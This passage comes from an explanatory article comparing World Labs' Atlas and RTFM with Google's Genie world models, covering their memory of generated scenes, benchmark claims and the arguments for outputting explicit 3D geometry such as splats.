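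In the company's reconstruction examples, Atlas reconstructs what the photographs show and fills in the rest. From one photograph of a garden, it generated an aerial view in which the garden was accurate and everything around it was invented. Adding a second photograph made the cottage next door accurate, and adding a third did the same for the main house. In another example, Atlas used between 2 and 25 ground-level photographs of Stanford's Main Quad to generate views from high above the campus.

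World Labs says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that Atlas outperforms the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction. For generation along a camera path, outside raters preferred Atlas to the video model MiniMax H3 75% of the time and to Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. Rubloff points out that World Labs itself measured every published figure and reran the competing models, and that it released no paper, model card or code with the announcement.

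The results of such reruns can depend on which version of a model is tested. Facebook Research labelled the main VGGT-Ω version from May 2026 as unsuitable for benchmarking and didn't release a version retrained for benchmarking until September. A comparison with the earlier version might therefore underestimate the method.

Atlas also differs from its rivals in data, size and training, so its lead doesn't show how much the camera poses contributed. World Labs says performance improves with more training compute, but the same would be true of many models with no spatial context.

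One Hacker News user saw falling dominoes appear and disappear in the demonstrations, and another noticed that time seemed to stand still whenever the camera moved. Johnson replied that Atlas can handle some motion, such as cars in a street, but that the company plans to improve this. A memory of posed frames helps least with motion, so the design would lead one to expect this weakness, though training data could also explain it.

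In November, World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) introduced a real-time version that streams views from cloud graphics processors to a web browser at up to 15 frames per second while the user controls the camera. For worlds that start from a single image, Atlas first generates other viewpoints and stores them in the spatial context, so Frameboy has stored views to retrieve from most directions. World Labs says RTFM was mainly for moving between existing viewpoints, while Atlas is much larger, was trained on orders of magnitude more data, and can create a scene from scratch.

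Frameboy still runs far below the 60 frames per second in the company's cost argument, and World Labs acknowledges that running it is expensive compared with rendering on the user's own device. Splats avoid this problem because a user's device can draw them at high frame rates once the scene exists. The company released Atlas with creative tools and a developer interface a week later. AMD, which is set to acquire World Labs, sells the kind of processors that such models need, so World Labs has a reason to stress how much computation they take. However, it made the cost argument nearly a year before announcing the deal in September 2026.

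### Genie remembers for minutes

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that users can walk through, without explicit 3D. Johnson told Hacker News users that Genie differs from Atlas mainly in its input. Atlas receives the camera's pose, while Genie 3 receives keyboard commands and has to learn how pressing an arrow key changes the view. If a Genie user holds "forward" for three seconds and then turns, the model has to infer where the camera is, and an error can put the user in a slightly different place on the way back.

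Genie's memory has improved quickly. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Genie 2 forgot what was out of view after about 10 seconds, and that Genie 3 extended this to several minutes. But Google later said at a 2026 game developers' conference that Genie 3's worlds start to lose consistency after about a minute because of limited memory, according to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*. Genie 4, released in October 2026, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026).

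Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected inconsistencies that viewers noticed in Google's demonstration videos. A second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds. A motorcyclist started without a helmet, as the prompt specified, but later had one. Google also acknowledges that objects and details can drift in longer sessions. The viewers were looking for faults in a few clips, so their examples can't show how often the faults occur.

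In Genie 4, Google partly addresses consistency with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which monitors the generated frames, plans the next steps of an event and checks whether they have happened. This could stop a character from abandoning an errand halfway through. It seems less suited to keeping a square tower from changing shape, because a written plan rarely includes the exact shape of everything in view.

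World Labs says RTFM's worlds are never forgotten, but this claim can't be compared directly with Genie's two minutes. Genie's worlds contain people who talk, changing weather and objects that users add as they go, while World Labs' examples are mostly still scenes. Popular AI suggests a fairer test, which is to place an object behind a wall, move away, return and check whether it is the same object in the same place. Running this test many times on both systems, after one minute and after ten, would show how much retrieval by location helps. Ideally, the tests would use still worlds first and then worlds in which objects have moved.

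Genie 4's faults also don't prove that it lacks an internal representation of space. It may represent the castle's shape well while frames showing the castle are in its context, and fail only after those frames are gone.

### Why World Labs wants explicit 3D output

World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) argues for outputting splats, even if Atlas can generate consistent frames without explicit 3D, by analogy with software. A language model would probably make mistakes if it tried to sort a million numbers by writing out the ordered list itself. It's better for the model to write a sorting program, which people can inspect, test and run again with the same result. A world model that generates only pixels is like the language model sorting the list itself, because nobody can open its hidden state and correct an error.

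Editing is the simplest example of the difference between an explicit 3D scene and stored frames. If a designer wants a sofa 30 centimetres further left, a program can subtract 0.3 from one coordinate of every point on the sofa, and all future views will show the change. With stored frames, the system has to alter every frame that shows the sofa, or it could later retrieve one with the sofa in its old position.

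Explicit geometry also makes measurement easy. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide has to pass between a sofa that ends at x = 1.2 metres and a table that starts at x = 1.9. A program can subtract the two numbers to get a gap of 70 centimetres. With only pictures, the robot needs another model to estimate the gap, perhaps from a view where the gap is hard to see.

Simulation requires even more, because a physics engine needs the positions of surfaces to calculate collisions, and several players or robots in one world need to share the same state. The June 2026 World Labs taxonomy cited above therefore separates renderers, which produce convincing views, from simulators, which produce a state that programs can compute with. It lists RTFM and Genie 3 as renderers. Johnson puts Atlas between the two groups because it generates views but can also predict explicit 3D.

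Explicit geometry can still be wrong. If a reconstruction is 0.8 times its true size, the 70-centimetre gap becomes 56 centimetres and a program will wrongly calculate that the robot can't pass. World Labs warns that generated geometry can look right but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other. A robot planning a route through a real building also can't rely on parts of the scene that the model filled in. For such uses, Johnson described a mode in which Atlas predicts a depth for each pixel of the input images and adds nothing that they don't show.

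Splats also suit some of these jobs poorly. One Hacker News user objected that designing a game level requires collision surfaces, which splats don't provide. Another, who makes design software, wanted surfaces with dimensions that users can edit. World Labs now offers a tool that converts splats into meshes, so it evidently considers splats one useful format among several.

All these arguments are about a model's output. The analogy with code even weakens the case for 3D tokens, because language models write programs with the same kind of tokens they use for prose. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to output a precise 3D scene from flat image patches, as VGGT already does.

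### What the designs imply for Li's claim

Li proposed 3D-aware methods for "tokenization, context, and memory". RTFM and Atlas closely fit the context and memory parts of that proposal. Their frames have positions in a shared space, which the models can use to select what to retrieve. But each frame is still a two-dimensional image. Adding a depth map gives every pixel a distance, but the result is still a grid of rows and columns seen from one camera. On the definitions used here, these frames are images with spatial positions, much like the patches in LLaVA-3D, except that the pose belongs to the whole frame.

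*Beyond Pixel Context Windows* (2026) goes further towards a three-dimensional memory with PERSIST, a world model that predicts how a hidden 3D scene changes and then renders frames from it. The paper reports that PERSIST has substantially better spatial memory than existing methods, most of which have no 3D representation. This is some evidence for storing the scene itself, but to show that frames aren't enough, PERSIST would have to beat a version of the same model that uses a memory of posed frames instead.

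World Labs' systems also have an advantage that Li's chair counter wouldn't have. In a generated world, the user steers a virtual camera, so the system has the camera's exact pose. In a real video, a system must first estimate the pose. Johnson wrote that real photographs of one place must overlap before Atlas can determine their locations. Two photographs that each show a similar chair against a blank wall would leave Atlas with the same problem as the three chairs in two frames, and storing them by location couldn't help until Atlas had determined the locations.
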